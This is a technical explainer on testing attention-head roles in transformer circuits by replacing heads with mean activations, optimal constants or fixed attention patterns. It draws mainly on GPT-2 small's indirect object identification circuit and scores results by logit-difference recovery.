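# Replacing attention heads with their mean activation or a value-only approximation: what logit-difference recovery shows

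## Attention heads, circuits and the logit difference

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its outputs. Researchers in this field often explain a language model's behaviour with a circuit. A circuit is a subset of the model's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers claim produces one behaviour. Many of these components are attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones. To test the role a circuit assigns to a head, researchers can replace the head with something simpler and measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. The replacement may be the head's average output, or a version of the head in which the input no longer affects where it reads from. If most of the preference remains, the behaviour may need less computation from the head than the circuit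 describes.

### From tokens to logits

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so a token whose logit is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

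The models in this report are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their parts in the order of computation. Each position in the text starts with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token there, and every layer adds further vectors to it. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. Attention heads add to it after reading from other positions, and feed-forward networks, usually called MLPs, add to it after processing each position separately. A matrix called the unembedding then converts the final total into logits. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and later layers can use the work of earlier ones only through what those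 layers added to it.

Because the final total is a sum, each logit is nearly a sum too, with one term for every component. It is not an exact sum because layer normalisation, a rescaling step just before the unembedding, makes each component's share depend on the size of everything else in the stream. A head's term covers only its direct contribution. A head that adds nothing useful to the logits directly can still matter a great deal, because later heads use its output.

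### What one head computes

Write x(s) for the residual stream at position s as it arrives at a given head. The head's output at position t is

h(t) = Σ A(t,s) · x(s) W_V W_O, summed over every position s up to and including t.

The value matrix W_V compresses x(s) into a shorter vector (64 numbers instead of 768 in GPT-2 small, the model used in most of what follows), and the output matrix W_O expands the result back to full width. A(t,s) is the weight, between zero and one, that position s receives in the output at t. For a given t the weights sum to one, and together they make up the attention pattern.

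Two more matrices produce the weights. W_Q turns x(t) into a query, and W_K turns each x(s) into a key. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their dimension, gives a raw score for position s, and a softmax over all the scores gives the weights. W_Q and W_K form the head's QK circuit, which determines where the head reads. The product W_V W_O is its OV circuit, which determines what the head writes from the positions it reads. Elhage and colleagues treat vectors as columns, so they write this product as W_O W_V. "Circuit" here means half of one head, but the word is also used for a collection of many heads that explains a behaviour.

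The two halves of a head, its QK and OV circuits, can be separated cleanly. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which they run a model twice, record every attention pattern on the first run, and impose those patterns on the second. If the model has only attention layers and layer normalisation is set aside, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the tokens. A head is therefore nonlinear only in how it computes its attention pattern. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, use the same separation to measure how similar two heads are. They swap the heads' QK circuits, then separately their OV circuits, and record how much the model's predictions change each time.

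After the first layer, x(s) contains both the token's own information and what earlier heads have added from elsewhere in the text. A head that reads from one word's position may therefore pick up information about another word.

### Mary, John and the drink

Replacement tests need a behaviour narrow enough to score. The standard one is indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next token is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S). S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of John, and END is the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

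Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates and 100 English first names, each a single token. Each template comes in two name orders. If A is the correct answer and B is the repeated name, the sentence above has the order ABBA (Mary, John, John, and then Mary as the completion). The BABA version opens with "When John and Mary" and is otherwise identical. Because the prompts use both orders, a name's position doesn't reveal the answer, and a rule such as "output the first name" would be correct only half the time.

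A set of reference prompts, called ABC, also fills the same templates, but with three different names. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". A name should still come next, but no name occurs twice, so there is no single right answer. Activations from ABC prompts are useful as substitutes because they keep the grammar of the sentence but lack the information needed to solve the task.

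### The logit difference

The logit difference is logit(IO) − logit(S) at END, which in the example sentence is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive value means that the model favours the correct name over the repeated one. Softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same total, which cancels in the ratio, so a logit difference of d makes "Mary" e^d times as probable as "John". Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. A prompt with that difference makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. The correct name had the higher logit on 99.3 per cent of prompts.

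The guide *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) advises including at least one measure that is roughly linear in the logits, such as the logit difference, because the effects of most interventions add up in the logits. Probability, the more obvious measure, is exponential in the logits, so it inflates changes near a threshold and hides changes elsewhere.

The logit difference ignores every token except the two names. GPT-2 small gives the correct name a mean probability of only 49 per cent. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the same model gets 79.7 per cent of IOI prompts right, presumably because that test requires the correct name to outscore every other token in the vocabulary. This is far below the 99.3 per cent it gets right when only the two names are compared.

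In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed the task through the training of Pythia, a family of open models. At an early checkpoint, the 160-million-parameter version favoured the repeated name, with a mean logit difference of −0.753. Neither name was close to being the model's top prediction. On average, the repeated name ranked about fifteenth in the vocabulary and the correct one about twenty-ninth. By the end of training, the mean logit difference had reached +3.790. Because the logit difference can rise merely because the wrong name's logit has fallen, Dahiya and Blondin also report a stricter margin, in which the correct name must also beat a third name that does not appear in the prompt.

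### The heads in the IOI circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues describe contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, each at particular token positions, and accounts for most of the model's logit difference. They summarise it as three steps: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The heads fall into seven groups. Head 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, both numbered from zero.

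| Group | Heads | Where they act and what they read | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | The token after S1, reading S1 | Copy information about the first "John" one step along |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2, reading S1 | Signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2, reading the token after S1 | Supply the same signal by another route |
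| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END, reading S2 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END, reading mostly IO | Raise the logit of the name they read |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END, reading names | Lower the logit of the name they read |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END, with varied patterns | Take over when the name movers are gone |

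The name movers come late in the model and act directly on the logits. On average, they place 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. Wang and colleagues tested what these heads would write if they attended perfectly to a name. They took the residual stream at the name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's OV circuit and then by the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. It was more than 95 per cent of the time for all three name movers, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. The OV circuits therefore copy whichever name the head attends to, and the attention pattern selects the correct one.

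That pattern depends on the S-inhibition heads, which write into the residual stream at END, where the name movers form their queries. When Wang and colleagues replaced this input with its counterpart from ABC prompts, the name movers' attention shifted from the correct name towards the first "John". They then separated two signals that the S-inhibition heads transmit: which name is repeated, and where it first appears. To measure each signal's effect, they substituted outputs that the same four heads produce on altered prompts. With both signals intact, the logit difference was 3.55. Replacing John with a random name while keeping the position signal lowered it to 2.45. Reversing the position signal while keeping the name lowered it to −0.99, and reversing both gave −3.16. A simple sum of the two effects fits these results well, with a weight of 2.31 for position and 0.99 for the name, so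 position matters more than twice as much.

The induction heads show that a head's label can mislead about its role in a circuit. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens: it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and it raises that token's logit. In the IOI circuit, the output of these heads matters as a pointer to the first "John", not for copying. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the output comes to serve as a pointer.

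The negative name movers have much the same properties as the name movers, but with the sign reversed. Wang and colleagues speculate that they hedge the model's predictions to avoid a high loss when it is confidently wrong. The researchers found the backup name movers only after knocking out all three name movers together and searching again for heads that affected the logits. Only four of the eight backups closely resemble name movers when the name movers are intact, and one of the others mostly attends to and copies the first "John". The eight are grouped together because of how they behave after the knockout, and this behaviour complicates any test that works by removing a head.

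### Could something simpler have done?

Descriptions like those in the table can easily overstate the evidence. Haklay and colleagues looked again at head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, which an earlier circuit study had labelled a previous-token head. On 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases.

The three-step procedure can fail on prompts outside the original templates. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) inserted "Mary was happy" into the middle of the prompt, so that both names occur twice before the final blank. Discarding every repeated name would then leave no name to output, but GPT-2 small still favoured Mary, with a mean logit difference of 2.118, or odds of roughly 8 to 1.

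A model's accuracy does not show which heads produce its answers. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs of one language model and found that networks of comparable accuracy carried out the same task with one head, two, or at least three. In GPT-2 small, they transplanted head outputs at END from one IOI prompt into another with a different answer. They tried all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads to find the smallest one that would transfer the answer. A head can take part in the model's normal operation and still be missing from that smallest set, so being part of a circuit is different from being necessary for the behaviour.

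The same doubt applies inside a single head. Saying that an S-inhibition head finds the second "John" and passes on the position of the first implies that its attention pattern responds to the prompt and that its output changes from one prompt to the next. The behaviour might need both, or it might survive if a fixed output replaced the head's own, or if the OV circuit ran on a fixed attention pattern. How could researchers who say that a head performs a computation find out whether something simpler would have been enough?

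## Replacing a head's output with its mean activation

The simplest replacement for a head's output is a constant vector. Mean-activation replacement, which most papers call mean ablation, uses the head's own average output as that constant. If the model still gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one after this replacement, the behaviour does not need that head's output to vary with the prompt.

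### Running the replacement

Researchers first choose a reference set, which is the collection of prompts to average over. They run the unmodified model on every prompt in the set, record what the head writes at each position t, and take the mean:

h̄(t) = (1/n) Σ hᵢ(t), summed over the n prompts in the reference set.

They then run the model on the test prompts, replacing the head's output with h̄(t). Everything after the head runs normally, so the constant can change the logits both directly and through its effect on later heads and MLPs. Finally, they compare the logit difference with that of the unmodified model.

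Wang and colleagues compute a separate mean for each sentence template, because the same position may hold a subject in one template and a conjunction in another. They also treat each head at each position as a separate unit, so they can replace a head's output with a constant at S2 and keep its real output at END. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, average over 20,000 IOI prompts from all templates together, position by position. Only the longest prompts reach the last positions, so an average there would identify the prompt it came from. They therefore pool all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, use the broadest reference set, freezing components at their mean over the model's whole training distribution of Python code.

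### What the constant keeps and what it deletes

On any test prompt, a head's output is the sum of the mean h̄(t) and a deviation, h(t) − h̄(t). The replacement removes the deviation, which leaves the information that is the same for every prompt in the reference set and averages out the information that varies. Wang and colleagues give the example of a head that outputs a name. Its mean still indicates that the head is outputting a name, but no longer which one.

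The choice of reference set determines which claim the experiment tests. Wang and colleagues average over ABC prompts, which have three different names, to remove the signal that a name is repeated. That signal helps the model solve the task, and a mean over IOI prompts would preserve it because every IOI prompt repeats a name. A mean over ordinary web text would remove more, including whatever the head contributes to the grammar of the templates.

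| Reference set | Kept, if the head encodes it | Deleted | What a surviving logit difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI prompts, one template and one name order | Grammar, the fact of a repeat, where the repeated name first stood | Which names appear | The head need not track the particular names |
| IOI prompts, one template and both name orders | Grammar, the fact of a repeat | Also where the repeated name first stood | The head need not track names or their order |
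| ABC prompts, one template | Grammar | Also the fact of a repeat | The head need not supply anything specific to IOI |
| Web text | Whatever is common to the head's output on text in general | Also the grammar of the template | The head need not respond to this kind of sentence at all |

The S-inhibition heads illustrate how much the choice of prompts to average over can matter. When these heads kept their signal for the repeated name's first position but lost their signal for which name it was, the logit difference was still 2.45. In ABBA prompts, the repeated name is always the second name when it first appears, so a mean over ABBA prompts alone would keep the position signal and should leave a logit difference near 2.45 on those prompts. A mean over ABC prompts should remove both signals, and the weighted sum that Wang and colleagues fitted to their results then predicts a logit difference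 of about zero. Both values are predictions, not measurements of mean-activation replacement, but they imply that two researchers replacing the same four heads in the same model could disagree about whether most of the preference survives or none of it.

The choice of reference set makes little difference to the name movers' direct contribution. Let u_IO and u_S be the unembedding vectors of the correct name and the repeated name. If a head writes a constant vector a, it adds a · (u_IO − u_S) to the logit difference, setting aside the final rescaling. Both names are drawn at random from the same list, so this term averages to zero over many prompts, whatever a is, and no constant can preserve what the name movers contribute directly. If much of the logit difference remains after they are replaced, the rest of the model must be supplying it.

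### Zero, a random draw or the best constant

The mean is one of several possible substitutes for a head's output, and zero is the crudest. Zeroing a head removes its average output as well as its deviation from that average, and later components may rely on the average as a fixed bias. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results and suspected this was the reason. Zero has a clearer meaning in a model trained with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training. But Li and Janson point out that dropout also encourages a model to spread the same computation over many components, which makes the model harder to separate into parts.

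Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another input, usually chosen at random. The replacement is a value the head really produces, but it contains information about the wrong prompt. Li and Janson illustrate this with a classifier that has two possible inputs, two labels, and one component that tells the inputs apart. Without the component's information, the classifier can at best give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead supplies the value for the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of one, and the loss is infinite.

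The logit difference is less sensitive to this than a loss is. Let f(a) be the logit difference on a given prompt when the head writes a. If f is linear, the average of f over random draws equals f at the average draw, so resampling and mean replacement give the same result on average. For example, when the S-inhibition heads' outputs are replaced on an ABBA prompt, the fitted weights predict a logit difference of about +2.3 with outputs from an ABBA prompt that has other names, and about −2.3 with outputs from a BABA prompt. The average is zero, which is also the prediction for a mean over both orders. If the two methods use the same reference set but give different average logit differences, the cause is nonlinear processing after the head.

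Li and Janson propose a constant chosen for its effect. Let M(x) be the model's output on prompt x, and M(x, a) its output when the component writes a. Optimal ablation uses

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(x, a), M(x) ) ],

where E is the average over the task's prompts and L is a loss that measures how far the altered output is from the original one. Li and Janson use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They find a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean. For a head, they optimise the shorter vector that goes into the output matrix W_O, because a full-width constant could write to parts of the residual stream that the head itself can never reach.

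No replacement that ignores the prompt can give a lower expected loss than a*, the constant that minimizes it. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can do better. The expected loss of a random draw is an average of the expected losses of constants, so it cannot be lower either. The mean is itself the best constant in one special case, when the rest of the model is linear in the component's output, the loss is squared distance, and the component's value is independent of how the rest of the model processes it. Transformers are generally far from linear, and Li and Janson note that the mean can then be an arbitrarily poor choice.

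Replacing a head's output with its mean can overstate the head's importance because a replacement can do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that the model was using. Spoofing inserts information that makes the model treat the prompt as a different one, or that contradicts what other components supply and produces activations unlike any in training. Only the damage from deletion reflects what the head contributes. Every constant deletes the same information about the prompt, so if one constant does more damage than another, the extra damage comes from spoofing.

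On the IOI task, Li and Janson replaced each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs in turn and measured the KL divergence from the unmodified model, which the table lists as the gap. Counterfactual replacement takes the component's value from the same sentence with random distinct names, so the substitute still matches the prompt's wording.

| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component |
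|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Random draw from IOI prompts | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean over prompts with random names | 0.0412 | 31.7% |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% |

For the median component, replacing the mean with a better constant removes about two thirds of the damage. The two means have almost the same average gap, but this is weak evidence that the reference set matters little for heads whose function depends on a repeated name. Li and Janson's means mix the templates, and the average covers all 156 components, only 26 of which are in the IOI circuit.

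The constant also affects judgements about whole circuits. Li and Janson searched for circuits of 1,000 connections, out of 32,491 in their graph of the model, and replaced everything outside them. The gap was 62 per cent lower with optimal constants than with means. They also rescored the hand-built IOI circuit. With the other replacements, their search found circuits that had fewer connections than the hand-built one and gaps 84 to 85 per cent lower. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29 per cent lower. Much of the hand-built circuit's apparent failure may therefore have come from the constants used outside it.

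Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation, because it searches for whatever value keeps the output intact, may activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think a model is unlikely to have many such spare mechanisms for a complex task, since redundancy wastes capacity. However, the backup name movers in IOI are one known case.

If replacing a head's output with its mean preserves the logit difference, a constant is enough, but if the logit difference falls sharply, another constant might still have worked. A large gap under the optimal constant is stronger evidence that the model needs the head's output to vary, although this gap concerns the full set of output probabilities, while the logit difference compares only two tokens. Li and Janson also suggest an intermediate test that learns several constants and uses the best one for each prompt. If two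 or three were enough, the head would only be sorting prompts into a few classes. However, the test uses the correct answer to choose the constant, so a good score would not show that the model could make that choice itself.

### A feature that lost its head

Replacing a head's output with zero instead of its mean can change whether a circuit appears to exist. In May 2026 an independent researcher looked for the attention head responsible for one feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. It came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of components, each active on few inputs. The researcher used 2,000 test sequences in which a pair of tokens A B appears and A then appears again, so that B should come next.

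| Head in layer 12 | Change in the feature after zeroing | Change after replacement with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zeroing each head's output clearly suggests that head 3 is the source of the feature. When each output is replaced with its mean instead, the largest change comes from head 2 and is an increase, so no head looks like the source. The two methods sometimes agree. Replacing head 6's output with either zero or its mean lowered a different feature by about 30 per cent.

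The researcher attributed the disagreement to the use of zero, a value the model's heads never output in training. Another possible explanation is the reference set. The mean was taken over the test sequences, which all contained a repeat, so it may have kept some of the signal that activates the feature. Wang and colleagues used ABC prompts to avoid this problem. Taking the mean over sequences without repeats would help distinguish the two explanations. The broad result held when the researcher retrained the autoencoder with two other random seeds, but the effect sizes come from one run on one layer of one model.

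### The objections to mean ablation

In *Causal scrubbing*, Chan and colleagues (2022) argue, for three reasons, against testing whether a component matters by replacing its output with zero or the mean. They prefer to replace it with a randomly drawn output, and they build this into a wider method for testing explanations of a model.

One problem with replacing a head's output with its mean is that the head may never produce that value. If its outputs form a ring of points, for example, their mean lies in the empty middle. Training did not constrain how later layers respond to such a value, so the altered model may do better or worse than it should.

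The second objection follows from this. Replacing a module's output with its mean can change the model's error even on data where the module is irrelevant, because the model happens to react in some way to the unfamiliar value. Chan and colleagues imagine a regression model that happens to give larger answers when one module is set to its mean. On data where that module is irrelevant, the replacement increases the error if the model's predictions are generally too high, which makes the module look important, and reduces the error if they are generally too low.

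The third is that a constant removes variation the model may depend on. Chan and colleagues give the example of a model with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout. It normally uses M1 and M2, but when dropout disables M2, M3 takes over and performance barely drops. Replacing M2's output with its mean, which is zero here, also makes M3 take over, so M2 seems to have been doing nothing. Replacing it with a random draw lowers performance, because M2 then supplies a wrong value. Chan and colleagues call the example somewhat unrealistic, but GPT-2 small's backup name movers take over in a similar way.

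Gao and colleagues answer these points in an appendix. They use mean activations to test circuits in transformers that they trained with most weights set to zero, and they concede that this is a strictly weaker test than using random draws. In their early experiments, passing was much harder with random draws. They nevertheless argue that the loss in faithfulness is "not so bad". An unfamiliar value matters only if the circuit depends on the components outside it, and even then it should hurt performance much more often than it helps. Unpredictable effects should also make a circuit look worse on average. To address the third objection, they remove the circuit itself and confirm that performance collapses.

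Their defence works best against the first two objections. Li and Janson's measurements suggest that replacing a head's output with its mean usually does too much damage, which makes a logit difference that survives the replacement more convincing. But their evidence concerns averages, so a particular head could still be an exception.

The third objection is harder to answer, and it directly affects what we can infer from high recovery. In the three-module example, a researcher who wrongly left out M2 would propose M1 and M3 as the circuit. Removing those two would presumably ruin performance, because the model needs M1, so the wrong circuit would pass the check. Gao and colleagues say only that the check makes this problem less likely. In such a case, we can conclude that the model can produce the behaviour without variation in M2, but not whether it normally does so.

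Random draws can also miss parts of the computation if the prompts they come from are too similar. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the model must determine whether a variable in a Python program holds a set or a string. The prompts come in pairs that share a variable name. Swapping activations within a pair leaves the name intact, so a circuit can score well without the components that copy the name to the end of the prompt. Using the mean over all Python code instead removes the name, so the circuit must include those components. Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get high-scoring circuits with such swaps, but they found the circuits unsatisfying.

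### Heads that a model can lose and heads that it cannot

Larger models contain many heads whose removal has little effect on performance, at least on a given input. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, examined 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They scored every head in several ways, zeroed the heads that passed a threshold, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. On average, they could zero 12.18 per cent of the heads and keep accuracy within 1 per cent of the original. The share ranged from 5.76 per cent in one Qwen model to 20.60 per cent in one OLMo model.

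The most reliable sign of an inactive head was a small output relative to other heads in its layer. Attention patterns were less reliable. Many heads attend mostly to the first token, which often contributes almost nothing, and earlier work treated these heads as dormant. Selecting heads by that pattern alone identified only 4.61 per cent of heads as removable on average.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the heads afresh for each input, so the 12 per cent is not a fixed set of useless heads, and a head with almost no output on one question may be active on the next. The result also does not carry over directly to replacement with the mean. Zeroing a head changes little when its output is already close to zero, but its mean over other inputs could be much larger, and inserting that mean could do more harm. Inserting the mean changes nothing when a head's output is the same on every input,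 but a head can have a small output on one input without meeting that condition.

The model depends far more on some other heads. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) looks for heads that find a fact in a long text when the question does not repeat the fact's wording. Its method, LOCOS, measures how far a head's output pushes the model towards the correct answer. LOCOS takes the dot product of what the head writes from each position and the answer token's unembedding vector, then subtracts the contribution of the surrounding text from that of the passage containing the fact. The main test was NoLiMa, a benchmark of such questions. Answers were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the expected answer appears in order in the model's reply.

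In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 5 highest-scoring LOCOS heads lowered ROUGE-L from 0.401 to 0.321, and disabling 50 of the model's 1,152 heads by the same ranking lowered it to 0.000. Disabling random sets of up to 50 heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. When Gema and colleagues instead disabled the 50 heads that most often attend to a token and then output it, the score fell only to 0.292. Disabling the LOCOS heads also cut accuracy on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, from 0.55 to 0.08. Recall of facts from training and simple arithmetic remained close to normal, so the heads do not matter equally for all tasks.

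The collapse after disabling the heads LOCOS selects depends on those heads reading from the relevant passage, not only on their raising the answer's logit. Gema and colleagues tested this by disabling the 50 heads with the lowest LOCOS scores, which also contribute strongly to the answer's logit but do so mainly from text outside that passage. The model's score stayed near its starting point.

Gema and colleagues replace a head's query with its average over 50 calibration trials and leave the value and output matrices unchanged. (A passage on their software instead describes setting the queries to zero.) They call this mean ablation, although it does not replace the head's output with a constant. The query no longer varies with the input, but the head still writes information from the text. Gema and colleagues expect the head's attention to become roughly uniform, but the keys still depend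 on the text, so some positions may receive more attention than others. The intervention mainly removed the 50 heads' ability to attend selectively, and in Qwen3-8B that was enough to bring the score to zero.

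## Removing attention while keeping the value projection

A head's output depends on the prompt through both the attention pattern and the contents of the positions it reads. Mean-activation replacement removes both dependencies, while an attention-free replacement removes only the first. The value and output matrices still act on the actual prompt, but the prompt no longer affects where the head reads. If most of the logit difference remains, the behaviour may depend on information the head carries, but it doesn't depend on the head selecting where that information comes from.

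"Attention-free" covers several different replacements, however, and they can give opposite verdicts on the same head.

### Three ways to fix the pattern

Each replacement starts from the head's ordinary output, h(t) = Σ A(t,s) · x(s) W_V W_O, and puts fixed weights in place of A(t,s). The simplest gives all the weight to the current position:

h_own(t) = x(t) W_V W_O.

The head then moves nothing between positions. A second option gives equal weight to every position up to t:

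h_uniform(t) = (1/t) Σ x(s) W_V W_O.

The third uses the head's average pattern over a reference set of n prompts:

h_fixed(t) = Σ Ā(t,s) · x(s) W_V W_O, where Ā(t,s) = (1/n) Σ Aᵢ(t,s).

The averaged attention weights still sum to one. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (Li, Tai et al., 2026) shows that, of all fixed patterns, the average has the smallest expected squared distance from the head's real patterns. The remaining distance is the variance of those patterns across inputs, so heads with stable patterns are the easiest to approximate. But a close approximation of the pattern can still give inaccurate logits, because a small shift of attention between two positions changes the logits a lot if those positions have opposite effects on them.

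The average pattern is easy to confuse with the average output. If x̄(s) is the mean residual stream at position s, the head's mean output over the reference set is

h̄(t) = Σ [ Ā(t,s) · x̄(s) + Cov(A(t,s), x(s)) ] W_V W_O.

The covariance term reflects any tendency of the head to attend more to a position when it holds particular content. Mean-activation replacement keeps the average effect of that tendency but discards the current prompt's content, while the fixed pattern keeps the content and discards the effect. Neither replacement is a milder version of the other, so a head can pass either test while failing the other.

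A fixed pattern can also be based on a hypothesis about what the head does. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis describes tests at Redwood Research on small attention-only models. The researchers replaced a previous-token head's pattern with exact attention to the previous token, which recovered 99 per cent of the difference in loss caused by ablating the head.

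An induction head needs something more flexible, because the position it should attend to depends on where the current token last appeared. Redwood tested a simple rule in which one such head attends to the first token and to exact matches. This recovered about 65 per cent of the difference, and allowing for matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10 per cent. The rule still depends on the prompt, so the experiment tests a simpler account of the head's attention rather than removing attention.

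### A head that reads three positions

Suppose that a name mover at END reads from just three positions: the two names and the last token. If it attended only to the correct name, it would add 3 to the logit difference. Attending only to the wrong name would subtract 3, and attending only to the last token would add nothing. The head gives these positions weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so it writes

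0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × (−3) + 0.1 × 0 = 2.1.

The weight on the correct name is 0.8 whether that name comes first (ABBA) or second (BABA).

| Replacement | Written on ABBA prompts | Written on BABA prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Own-position value | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform average | 0 | 0 |
| Average pattern, both name orders | 0 | 0 |
| Average pattern, ABBA prompts only | 2.1 | −2.1 |
| Mean activation, random names | 0 on average | 0 on average |

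Averaging over both name orders gives weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the contributions from the two names cancel. Averaging over ABBA prompts alone leaves the weights at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the head appears not to need input-dependent attention. If a share p of the reference prompts are ABBA, the fixed pattern writes 2.1 × (2p − 1) on an ABBA prompt. With three ABBA prompts for every BABA prompt, it writes 1.05, half the original amount.

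The ABBA-only result is correct for ABBA prompts, where always reading the first name gives the right answer. But using only those prompts removes the head's need to select a name. The same fixed pattern favours the wrong name on every BABA prompt, and its average contribution to the logit difference is zero over a test set with equal numbers of ABBA and BABA prompts. A test of whether a name mover needs its attention pattern should therefore include both orders in the reference set and the test set.

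The last row shows why it matters whether we fix a head's attention pattern or its output. On ABBA prompts, a head with a fixed pattern can still name the right person because it copies whichever name comes first, which no constant output can do. If a behaviour survives fixing the pattern but not fixing the output, it depends on information the head carries from the prompt, but not on the head adjusting where it attends.

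The example also shows how to limit the error from an imperfect attention pattern. Total variation distance is the share of attention that would have to move to turn one pattern into another. The head's output can change by at most this distance times the gap between the most positive and most negative positions. Here the gap is 6, so moving 5 per cent of the attention can change the output by at most 0.3. The pattern from both name orders is 0.35 away from the real one, which allows a change of up to 2.1, and the output falls by that full amount.

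*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) applies a bound of this kind to heads that feed neurons in a model's first MLP. The approximate patterns were about 0.05 away from the true ones. That error is probably small enough for the neurons in that work, which combine small contributions from many tokens, but there is less room for error when a name mover head has to distinguish between two names.

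The own-position value can fail in the opposite situation, when the head hardly uses the prompt. Suppose a head puts 0.95 of its attention on the first token, which adds nothing to the logit difference, and 0.05 on the last token. Earlier heads have written information about John to the last position, and this head's OV circuit would subtract 4 from the logit difference if all its attention were there. The own-position value therefore contributes −4, while the head actually contributes 0.05 × (−4) = −0.2.

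Replacing the head's output with its mean over prompts with random names changes its contribution from −0.2 to about zero, which is negligible. Using its average attention pattern preserves the −0.2, but using only the value at its own position gives −4. The attention pattern is the same on every prompt, and its main effect is to keep the output small. A researcher who tried only the own-position value could wrongly conclude that the behaviour depends on the head adjusting its attention to the prompt. This is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense, because the replacement does damage by inserting a signal that the head normally leaves out.

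### Methods that keep attention or assume it

A frozen attention pattern can still depend on the prompt. In pattern-preserving ablation, Olsson and colleagues run the model once and record every attention pattern, then rerun it on the same text with one head's output set to zero and the recorded patterns imposed. This removes the ablated head's values, but every later head attends to the same positions as before. An attention-free replacement instead keeps the head's values and lets later heads recompute their patterns.

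In an attention-only model, pattern-preserving ablation is equivalent to subtracting from the logits every term that passes through the head, apart from the effect of layer normalisation. By design, it excludes the head's influence on where later heads attend. That influence is the claimed role of the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, so ablating them this way should leave much of the logit difference intact even if the model depends on them.

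The same omission limited an earlier version of Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model affect one another and its output. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The earlier graph treated attention patterns as constants. It linked "Sally" in the prompt directly to "Sally" in the output but did not explain why the model had read from that position.

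Kamath and colleagues suppressed features for the names of aunts and uncles at the "Sally" token, but only where the relevant heads computed their attention. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". This attention step had selected the answer, but the graph had treated it as fixed.

Kamath and colleagues had to alter between about 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a position, a later head starts attending to it. Such compensation could also make an attention-free replacement look harmless, so that test is worth repeating with the other heads' patterns frozen.

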